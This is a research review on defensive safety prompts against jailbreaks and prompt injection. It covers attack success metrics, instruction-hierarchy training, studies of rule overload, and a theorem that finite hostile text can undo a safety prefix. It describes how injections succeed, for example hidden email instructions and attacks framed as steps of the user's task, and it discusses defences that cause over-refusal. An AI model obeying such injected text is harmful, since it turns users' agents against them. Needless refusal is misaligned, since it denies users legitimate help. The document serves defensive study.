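# Defensive prompts against short adversarial inputs: who gains from added context

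## How trusted instructions and untrusted text share one context window

Defensive prompting is the practice of adding text to a language model's input so that the model refuses harmful requests or ignores instructions from people with no right to give them. A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit of roughly three quarters of an English word. Its context window is all the text it can read at once. A developer building a product on the model writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before anything the user types. The part that tells the model what to refuse or ignore is the safety preamble. Developers also add examples of refusals or put markers around outside material. An attacker's text ends up in the same context window, and the model has to distinguish it from the developer's instructions.

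### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a developer builds a program that summarises email, with a system prompt asking for two sentences per message. The user asks what came in this morning. One message, from a caterer, lists Thursday's lunch menu and asks whoever handles the message to begin the reply with the word "Thursday". The program joins the system prompt, the user's request and the email end to end and passes the result to the model. A human assistant would report that the caterer wants a reply starting with that word. The model may do the same, or it may begin its own summary with "Thursday", because the caterer's sentence has the form of an instruction and the way the program built the input doesn't stop the model from following it.

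Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, write a model's response as Y = g(I ⊕ C), where g is the model, I the instruction, C the material to work on, and ⊕ joins two strings. In the joined string, the only boundary between I and C is whatever characters the developer put there. Many applications join the two with templates, which have slots for text that arrives while the program runs. The model then receives what *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) calls "one flat token stream" and must infer which parts carry authority.

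Untrusted text can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning it can also act, for instance by sending mail or running code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The sender doesn't need to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises it.

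Computer security has met this kind of problem before. Callers could once steer telephone exchanges by whistling, because control signals travelled on the same line as voices. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that a new standard ended this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the input in a form that the database engine can never interpret as a command. David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models can't be fixed in the same way, because they only predict the next token and don't treat instructions and data differently as a database does.

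Special markers in a chat model's context window label each stretch of text as system prompt, user message, tool output and so on, and developers train models to rank these roles. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these markers determine the role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical web text in each role's markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled the users' text in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88%, and "tool" never reached 20%, so the markers did not determine how the models represented that text. The "user" probability also predicted whether attacks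 succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% for injected commands with the lowest "user" probability to 70% for those with the highest.

The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. In a side finding relevant to long preambles, the models represented a token less strongly as system text the further it was from the start of the input, and inserting system markers made no difference.

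*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible, even with training, in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space without enforcing a separation between them. OpenAI, in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard boundary. Defensive text can still be useful, because the impossibility proof rules out a guarantee but doesn't determine how often attacks succeed or how much effort they take.

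### How text in the window steers a model

Defensive and hostile text both work partly through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). A model given the lines "dog: chien" and "cat: chat", then "bread:", will probably continue with "pain", although nobody asked for French. Each example is called a shot, and the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the window. Microsoft counts the ability to set a task through instructions and examples among the key innovations of modern models, and traces the new attacks to it. Developers can supply shots in which the assistant declines, while many-shot jailbreaking relies on an attacker supplying shots in which it complies.

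Attention is the operation by which a model draws on other tokens while it processes the current one. The model computes a score s for the current token and every token before it, and converts the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The attention weights are positive and sum to one, so one passage can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose an injected instruction takes up 20 tokens in a context of 20,000. With equal scores, it would get 0.1% of the weight. If each of its tokens scored 5 points above the rest, it would get about 13%, since exp(5) is roughly 148. A longer context therefore reduces a passage's share, but higher relevance scores can more than make up for this. A real model repeats this calculation many times in each layer, with different scores each time, so no single weight decides the output. Geng and colleagues nevertheless found that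 when a model follows an instruction, the first token it generates puts extra weight on that instruction's tokens. Their defence uses this pattern to find and delete injected text. They built it for long contexts, where the detectors they tested, most of them designed for short inputs, did poorly at finding a few injected tokens among thousands of others.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes input meant to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it, a third party misleads the model by placing instructions in the conversation, typically inside a web page or an email, which makes the user the victim. Usage varies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls an injection "direct" when a malicious user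 types the text and "indirect" when it comes from an outside source, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection if the user's text impersonates a more privileged role.

When defending against an injection, the developer usually knows which passages came from outside and can mark them, as Microsoft's spotlighting does. Marking helps little against a jailbreak, because the suspect text is the request the model is supposed to answer, so the preamble has to describe what to refuse.

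Some injections don't look like commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like office correspondence about a restructuring, and it worked half the time in testing. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, includes an audit of the attacks that still succeeded. Many presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task.

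### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually score a defence by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates tend to count goals instead of attempts, and that some studies treat a goal as met if any one of many tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. One study they examined made 392 tries per request. With that many tries and p at 1%, the chance is 98%. The same defence could therefore have a reported attack success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on whether the study counts tries or goals.

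Anthropic reports attack success per attempt and per scenario for Claude Fable 5.1. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios. If every attempt had carried the same 9.26% chance, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40. It never succeeded in the other nine, so the weakness lay in particular scenarios, which an average over attempts hides. The 9.26% rate is also weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because a safety classifier had rerouted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

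Success rates depend just as much on the attacker. A static attack comes from a fixed list written without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker revises the attack against a particular defence until it works. On a static benchmark of 1,804 attacks drawn from public contests, Anthropic reports an attack success rate against Fable 5.1 of 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% for fifteen. On the coding scenarios alone, the rate for fifteen attempts was 0.3%. The 9.26% came from an attacker that the security company Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios, and a stronger version, trained for longer, reached 56.87%. The two tests use different scenarios, so the ratio between their results doesn't measure exactly how much adaptation helps. Gray Swan had also trained the first attacker against earlier Claude models and then run it unchanged, so it was not fully adapted to the model under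 test. But as Anthropic notes, real attackers seldom know the target deployment or get 200 unnoticed tries.

A person or program must also judge whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, where attacks on each truly succeed 50% of the time. A judge with 80% accuracy on both can still report success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other if it errs towards "success" on the first and "failure" on the second. Tests of agents can often avoid this problem by checking mechanically whether the agent took the forbidden action.

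The standard attack success rate ignores effort, so an attack that works on the first query counts the same as one that uses its whole budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes discounting each success by the number of extra steps it took. But with the paper's setting, even a success that took the most steps scores 0.8 out of 1, so the corrected figure still mostly measures how often attacks succeed.

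### What each side pays

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for its model Claude Fable 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that rate, a preamble of 1,000 tokens adds 0.8 cents to every call, or $8,000 to a million calls. The application's operator also pays for the tokens in any injected paragraph, so the attacker pays nothing to have the model read it.

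The attacker's main expense is searching for wording that works, so the number of attempts matters. *SecPO* reports that its training method raised the mean number of queries behind a successful attack on the model Qwen3.6-27B from 109 to 227, and the mean cost from $5.92 to $34.90. That is a large increase for a single target, but if the same wording then works on a thousand inboxes, the cost is about 3.5 cents per inbox. Limiting attempts may therefore protect better than making attacks more expensive, provided the attacker cannot test wording on a private copy of the system.

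A third factor is how much each side knows about the other's text. The developer must write the preamble before seeing the attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* observes that the attacker writes later, often without having seen the system prompt. Geng and colleagues instead test their defence against an attacker who knows the system prompt, the model's parameters and the whole context. If a defence works only while its wording is secret, a single leak can make it useless.

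The last measure is lost usefulness. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) measures how often an agent completes users' harmless tasks, both without an injection and under attack. Comparing the first rate with and without a defence shows how much usefulness the defence removes when there is no attack. Ye and colleagues describe how this loss arises. A model that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will also refuse uploads its user wants. The second rate can be misleading because an attack can succeed without disrupting the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks that *SecPO* audited on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task.

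### Prompt text among other protections

Developers also protect models through training and the design of the surrounding system. Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Its examples of deterministic defences include access permissions and blocking known routes for leaking data. Prompt text is a probabilistic defence. David C recommends first setting deterministic limits on a system's actions, and treats marking outside text as a way to make attacks harder.

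Those outer layers can stop attacks that would succeed against the model alone. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks developed against an older model succeeded in 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards. When one safeguard inspected incoming material and another blocked dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios.

Measuring the effect of prompt text requires keeping everything else fixed, and the effect can be small. Anthropic credits the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt with better handling of harmful requests. In its longer test conversations about elections, however, one model generation responded appropriately 88% of the time without a system prompt and 93% of the time in the chat product, while the next went from 90% to 88%. The margins of error were five or six points.

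## Tests of long safety instructions in system prompts

A long safety preamble usually differs from a short one in more than length. It may contain more rules or explain each one more fully, and the extra text can put its first rules further from the user's message. To isolate length, an experimenter would write the same rules in 100, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens and run the same attacks against each version. Nobody appears to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) comes closest, measuring how well models follow 10 to 160 instructions at once, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Its rules are modeled on a test of ordinary instruction-following, so it measures compliance rather than resistance to attack.

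Some safety text can be better than none. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests whose purpose a model could work out only by combining information from its context. Adding a system prompt that asked the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information made all three tested models safer, and the effects on harmless requests varied.

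A safety prompt's distance from the attack also matters. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that a safety system prompt defended about as well against four static jailbreaks as methods that intervene in the model at every token. The researchers suspected that the prompt worked because it was close to the attack, so they inserted padding between the two. The protection shrank as the padding grew, until the model did worse than it had with the same padding and no safety prompt. A developer who appends text to a preamble also moves its earlier rules away from the attack. But the padding contained no safety rules, so the test doesn't show whether added rules would make up for the distance.

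### Adding more rules

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow a system prompt as rules are added to it. They took the system prompt of a real text-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules, each requiring specific text in the reply under a specific condition. They sent one message to trigger each rule, and passed a conversation only if the model followed every rule. They ran 100 conversations for each number of rules on each of five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. The models did reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass rates approached zero as the number rose. None of the messages contained an attack or contradicted the prompt.

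All-or-nothing scoring makes the decline look steeper than it is for any single rule. If a model follows each rule with probability q, independently of the others, it follows all n rules with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.8, this probability is 80% for one rule and about 1% for twenty. Each extra rule also added a message to the conversation, so the test can't separate the effect of more rules from the effect of a longer conversation.

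*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that as the number of instructions rose, the share of prompts in which a model followed all of them kept falling, while the share of individual instructions it followed stayed relatively steady. That average can hide a large drop in compliance with one of them. When a limit on characters per line was the only style rule for code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 97%. With five other instructions added, the rates were 20% and 2%. Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models with up to 500 rules, each requiring a keyword. According to *Prompt Design at Scale*, the strongest models stayed stable up to a point and then declined more sharply. Newer models can probably follow more rules than these did.

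A developer who adds rules about other dangers to a system prompt covers more cases, but may weaken the rules already there. An attacker who wants one forbidden answer only has to get the model to break the rule against it. Mu and colleagues collected system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and from HuggingChat, a free chat service. These prompts contained 5.1 checkable rules on average, well within the range where pass rates in their game were already falling.

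### Requests that conflict with the rules

Mu and colleagues adapted 14 real system prompts and wrote 239 test messages, some compatible with the prompt and some asking for something it forbids. In one case, the prompt tells the assistant to write only sales emails, and the user asks for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. The assistant should decline and ask what the user is selling. The messages contain no jailbreak tricks, but GPT-4o passed only 65.3% of the cases and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, passed 47.3%, while o3-mini passed 83.3%. About half the cases add a list of banned words to the prompt, which made them clearly harder for Llama 3.1, even after further training.

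Another 504 cases test whether the model stays on its task after seeing 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated one, such as translation. GPT-4o passed 54.6% of these and o3-mini 81.5%. For a version of Llama 3.1 that the researchers had trained further, the same number of examples was generally more distracting when spread over several turns than in a single message, and more turns made the cases harder. GPT-4o graded both sets and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 134 responses.

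A third test set, adapted from earlier work, shows the effect of conflict more clearly because it uses three levels of threat. GPT-4o followed rules that prohibit something in 100% of cases when the user's message was harmless, 99.1% when it plainly conflicted with the rule, and 92.1% when it was adversarial. The rates for DeepSeek V3 were 100%, 61.8% and 42.0%. A developer who tested the same preamble on both models with only harmless messages would have seen no difference in how often they followed these rules.

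Mu and colleagues then tried to improve adherence without rewriting the system prompts. The table gives pass rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percent. Tensor Trust is a set of attacks from an online game in which players defend a secret code. The last column measures whether the model follows ordinary formatting instructions in its system prompt.

| Remedy | Handwritten conflicts | Distracting examples | Rules under attack | Tensor Trust | Ordinary instructions |
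|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| Model checks and edits its answer | 51.5 | 69.8 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 70.4 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 57.7 | 78.8 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 |
| Training on realistic examples | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| The same, plus preference training | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 83.8 |

Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions for each token. It needs no training but roughly doubles the computation. The figures come from the best setting for each test. Training on realistic examples alone more than halved the score on distracting examples. Adding preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, brought the largest gains overall. The fully trained model beat GPT-4o mini on all five tests.

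The researchers also directly raised the attention weights on the system prompt's tokens and saw little improvement. This is a reason to doubt that a preamble fails only because the surrounding text dilutes it. If dilution were the only cause, restoring the preamble's share of the attention should have helped more.

On the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents, the two kinds of training together cut the attack success rate from 4.24% to zero. The untrained model completed only about a quarter of its users' tasks under attack, so some attacks on it may have failed because it was a poor agent.

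### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the model provider's system message outranks the application developer's message, followed by the user's message and finally the output of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it formally. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, and Bᵢ the set still allowed after considering that role. Starting from all possible responses and going down the ranking,

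Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

A model that follows this definition ignores a lower-ranking instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Taken literally, that would let the caterer's email from the earlier example succeed, because a two-sentence summary can begin with "Thursday" without violating any higher-ranking instruction. If the developer adds a sentence telling the model to ignore instructions in emails, the email conflicts with that sentence, and the model should follow the developer. Even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly could therefore need some defensive text.

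Guo and colleagues created GPT-5-Mini-R by training GPT-5-Mini on tasks simple enough for a short program to grade, such as never revealing a PIN or always answering in a certain format. For each task, an attacking model with no safety restrictions wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it within a fixed number of tries. The training rewarded responses that still obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. One group of tasks used harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure.

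| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests of conflicting instructions | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety specification for GPT-5-Mini-R | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Resistance to static injections against agents | 44% | 100% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, tasks like those in training | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, Tensor Trust | 91% | 90% |
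| Chat win rate against the older model o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

A safety specification is a written statement of what the model should refuse or handle carefully. Guo and colleagues wrote one for each category of prohibited content, put it in the system prompt, and tested the models on difficult conversations resembling those in ChatGPT. GPT-5-Mini-R was safer than GPT-5-Mini in every category when both had the same specification, so the improvement came from the training rather than better wording. GPT-5-Mini-R was also about as helpful with the specification as without it. A single specification for all categories brought the same improvement, which suggests that developers don't need to tailor the text to each danger.

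The results on over-refusal are good, but the perfect score comes from tasks much like those in training, so the almost unchanged Tensor Trust score is better evidence. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the last two rows of the table under the heading "No capability regressions", although both scores fell.

A defence tested only on attacks can easily appear stronger because it refuses more requests. Leaving the harmless requests out of training raised average robustness from 94.1% to 95.7% and the safety score from 95.7% to 97.4%. But it lowered the score for handling harmless requests correctly from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in the safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%.

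Guo and colleagues also found that extra defensive text helped GPT-5-Mini more than GPT-5-Mini-R, which was better at ranking its instructions. The defences they tested separately included explaining the instruction hierarchy in the system prompt, repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking one (prompt sandwiching), and having a second model check the output. Most of the defences made GPT-5-Mini more robust, and sandwiching did so with only a slight drop in capability. For GPT-5-Mini-R, small gains in robustness came with larger losses of capability, and some defences reduced both.

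GPT-5-Mini-R scored 100% against static injections, but human attackers sometimes succeeded against it. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 people to attack the models on tasks like those used in training. For each combination of model and task type, the people who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. Participants succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against GPT-5-Mini, after an average of 33 attempts per assignment, and in 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, after an average of 52. Adding a second model to check the output lowered the rate to 7.1%. An attacking model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-5-Mini-R also kept improving.

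*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns about short tests. Its researchers tried to extract a confidential system prompt in up to 500 rounds of attack. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour had leaked something, but none had failed completely. All of them had a critical leak within 300 rounds. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in all 500 rounds.

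### Giving the model more time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can refer back to the preamble as they work. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the length of this reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens in 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When a model reached the set length, they cut off its reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. When a model stopped early, they appended "Wait" to make it continue.

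The researchers' injection test used 500 prompts, each with a task, some data and an unrelated question hidden in the data. In one, the task is to interpret a statute, and the text about the statute ends by asking what a book is made of. The prompt instructed the model to follow only the task and never to treat the data as instructions. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the hidden questions when it reasoned for 100 tokens and about 75% when it reasoned for 16,000. In a second test, which used 570 attempts from Tensor Trust to extract a secret, its resistance rose from around 60% to 80% with longer reasoning. For this test too, the researchers added instructions, which ranked the system message above the user's and forbade disclosure.

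Wu and colleagues credit the gains mainly to these instructions, which they say longer reasoning let the models recognise and apply. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the tests without the instructions, so it's unclear how much the wording contributed. A third test supports their explanation indirectly. The researchers sent 450 harmful requests with no added safety text, and longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned. But harmful requests differ from injections in other ways, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity of these requests limits how much further reasoning can help.

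The benefit reversed when the researchers judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. For R1-Qwen-14B, resistance to the hidden questions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Wu and colleagues explain this with the formula for repeated attacks, counting tokens instead of tries. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of containing something harmful or secret, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

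How much this matters depends on the attack. A model does little harm if it considers a hidden question in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer, but a secret code that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer contains. Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In a public contest, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from each of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

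Hiding a model's reasoning also gives no protection if the model can act before it finishes reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models call tools during their reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of injections that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87%, even though the prompt warned that tool results might contain malicious instructions and told the model not to follow irrelevant ones. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunities to make a forbidden call.

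### A length test with learned vectors

The clearest published curve relating the length of a safety prompt to its effect comes from prompt tuning, which uses trained vectors instead of words. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. In prompt tuning, developers leave the model unchanged and train a short series of extra vectors to insert among those of the text. In *HiRoute*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method to make small open models safer, and varied the number of vectors on one of them, Mistral-7B.

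| Learned vectors | Safe responses | Helpfulness of safe responses, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.1% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 83.4% | 7.1 |
| 20 | 93.2% | 7.4 |
| 30 | 83.2% | 7.3 |
| 40 | 81.6% | 7.1 |

The rates are averages over three sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Without learned vectors, the model responded safely 53.2% of the time, so even the longest prompt helped a lot.

This is only a limited analogy for a written preamble. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts were harder to train on their limited data, about 2,200 examples, which isn't a problem for a developer who writes rules in English. Their vectors also come after the user's message, shortly before the model's answer, whereas a preamble comes first. They tested length on only one model, so the peak at 20 may not hold even for other learned prompts.

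The results also depended on the mix of learned vectors, some of which were general and others specific to particular risks such as cybercrime. With the total fixed at 20, increasing the number of general vectors from 11 to 19 raised the safety rate from 85.5% to 93.7% but lowered helpfulness from 7.5 to 6.7.

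## A theorem on how much text it takes to undo a safety prefix

Experiments can only test particular safety prefixes against particular attacks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. If a developer puts a safety prefix before the user's text, then under certain assumptions about the model, a finite amount of hostile text is always enough to undo it. For long prefixes, this amount grows roughly in proportion to the prefix's length.

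### A model as a mixture of two authors

In Wolf and colleagues' framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, a function B scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a given kind of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour expectation is the average score of the next sentence it would write. A well-aligned model might average close to +1 with no prompt, and the attacker looks for a prompt that makes the average negative.

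The framework treats the probability P that a model gives to any text as a weighted sum of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is ill-behaved and P₊ is well-behaved. It is as if someone had secretly picked one of two authors to write the whole text, choosing the bad one with probability α. The text gradually reveals which author it was. After a prompt s, the odds that the ill-behaved component is at work are

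α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

This is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. A prompt that P₋ is 100 times as likely to produce as P₊ multiplies the odds by 100. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each sentence raises or lowers the log odds. The prompt s includes both the developer's text and the attacker's, and the formula gives neither special authority.

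The theorems use four other quantities. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if each new sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than β on average to log(P₋/P₊), however many sentences from P₋ came before it. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how quickly evidence builds up that samples from one distribution didn't come from another. β′ is an upper limit on the average in the opposite direction, which is how much a sentence drawn from P₊ adds to log(P₊/P₋). The components are σ-similar if the variance of the log ratio over n sentences stays below nσ², so that the evidence in a passage is rarely far from its average. γ is a negative upper limit on the average score of P₋ that holds for any prompt.

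### The two theorems

Theorem 1 concerns a model with no safety prefix. If α is above zero and P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊, then for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

The proof builds the prompt from sentences drawn from P₋. A sequence of k such sentences carries more than βk of evidence on average, so at least one sequence carries that much. Wolf and colleagues show that the model's average score after a prompt s differs from that of P₋ by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s). If P₊(s)/P₋(s) is below αε/4, this difference is below ε. That requires log(4/αε) of evidence, so a prompt of log(4/αε)/β sentences is long enough.

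Because α appears only inside a logarithm, training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only log 1,000 (about 6.9) to the evidence required, or about one more sentence if β is 7.

Theorem 2 adds a safety prefix s₀, which is |s₀| sentences long and drawn from P₊. It assumes that P₋ stays distinguishable after any prefix ending in an ill-behaved sentence, and that P₋ is always more likely than P₊ to produce such a sentence. With probability 1 − δ, there is then a prompt that undoes the prefix, with a length of

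(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4) + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

The formula is given as published, although the proof has log(1/ε) in place of log(1/δ). The prefix adds at most β′|s₀| of evidence for P₊ on average. Because the variance is bounded, the evidence exceeds this amount by more than σ√(|s₀|/δ) with a probability below δ. The attacker uses one ill-behaved sentence to make the components distinguishable again, then adds a finite amount of text to cancel the prefix and overcome the prior.

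Two further theorems cover conversations and repeated sampling. In a conversation, the model's own refusals act like additional prefix, so an attacker who spreads hostile text over several turns needs enough of it to overcome both the refusals and the original prefix. If the developer generates n responses and keeps the best-behaved one, the length of an attack guaranteed to work grows by only (log n)/β sentences, while the compute for generating responses grows in proportion to n.

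### A worked example in log odds

This example uses illustrative numbers and base-10 logarithms, so adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose α is one in a million, which puts the starting log odds of the ill-behaved component at −6. Suppose also that each sentence of the safety prefix subtracts 0.25 and each adversarial sentence adds 1. A 12-sentence prefix lowers the log odds to −9, and nine adversarial sentences bring them back to zero, where the two components are equally likely. Two more adversarial sentences make the ill-behaved component 99% likely.

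The general formula for the break-even length is

N = (log(1/α) + evidence in the prefix) / (evidence per adversarial sentence)

| Sentences in the prefix | Evidence in the prefix | Break-even length at 1 unit per adversarial sentence | Break-even length at 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 48 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

If each adversarial sentence carries 3 units of evidence, six of them cancel a prefix eight times as long. At 0.25 units, the attacker would need 24 sentences even without a prefix, and one more for each sentence the developer added. The outcome therefore depends on how much evidence each side can put into a sentence, and the theorem by itself doesn't favour short attacks.

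### What the bounds leave open

The theorems give a prompt length that is enough for an attack, but shorter prompts may also work, as Wolf and colleagues note. Their suggestion that better-aligned models require longer attacks, and that limiting prompt length could therefore protect them in theory, doesn't follow from the theorems. A length limit would guarantee protection only if someone had proved that every shorter attack fails.

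The theorems also show only that a suitable prompt exists, but finding one may not be hard. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues prove that most prompts drawn from P₋ work once they are long enough. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they trained a copy of the 2023 model Llama 2 13B chat on ill-behaved statements and used its output as the attack. For a trait labelled agreeableness, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough, which was close to the length that worked. A default safety prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. They judged only the first sentence of each response, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would complete a long harmful task.

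In a separate test for the same trait, they estimated β at about 20 and β′ at about 30. A β of 20 means each sentence multiplied the odds by nearly 500 million. But they estimated both values from text written by the ill-behaved copy, whereas β′ in the theorem describes text from the well-behaved component, so the experiment didn't measure how much evidence a defensive sentence carries.

Formatting also made a large difference. The successful attack text contained the markers that open and close a user's turn. To measure β, the researchers instead used text separated by line breaks, because the chat model resisted it. The model stayed well-behaved as this text accumulated, although by their measure each sentence was strong evidence for the ill-behaved copy. Hostile text can accumulate without making the model misbehave if a component that produces such text has almost no weight in the model.

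The assumption of a fixed mixture is harder to test. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorems need one part to behave badly after every possible prompt, including a long safety prefix. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a looser version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, but they are unsure how completely this explains what AI assistants do. Even if they are right, the same character can change its behaviour after reading a rule. The theorems leave out this effect, which is much of what a developer hopes an instruction will achieve, because they treat the prefix only as evidence about which component is writing.

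### Why a short input might carry more evidence

Wolf and colleagues took the idea of a model as a superposition of characters partly from Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. Nardo argues that good conduct is only weak evidence of a good character, because a bad character can pretend to be good, while a line that a good character would never say is strong evidence of a bad one.

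Suppose, again for illustration, that a bad character writes a bad line 10% of the time and a good character 0.1% of the time. One bad line multiplies the odds of the bad character by 100, while a good line multiplies the odds of the good character by only 1.11, so it takes about 44 good lines to cancel one bad one. Under these assumptions, adding more examples of ordinary good behaviour to a preamble would be a slow way to defend a model.

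Nardo also suggests that stating a rule can hint that someone will break it. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants implies that people there have been discussing them. If a model draws the same inference, some sentences in a preamble could be weak evidence of good behaviour, or even evidence against it. The essay supports this with theory and anecdotes about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, not measurements, so it is a possible explanation for weak preambles.

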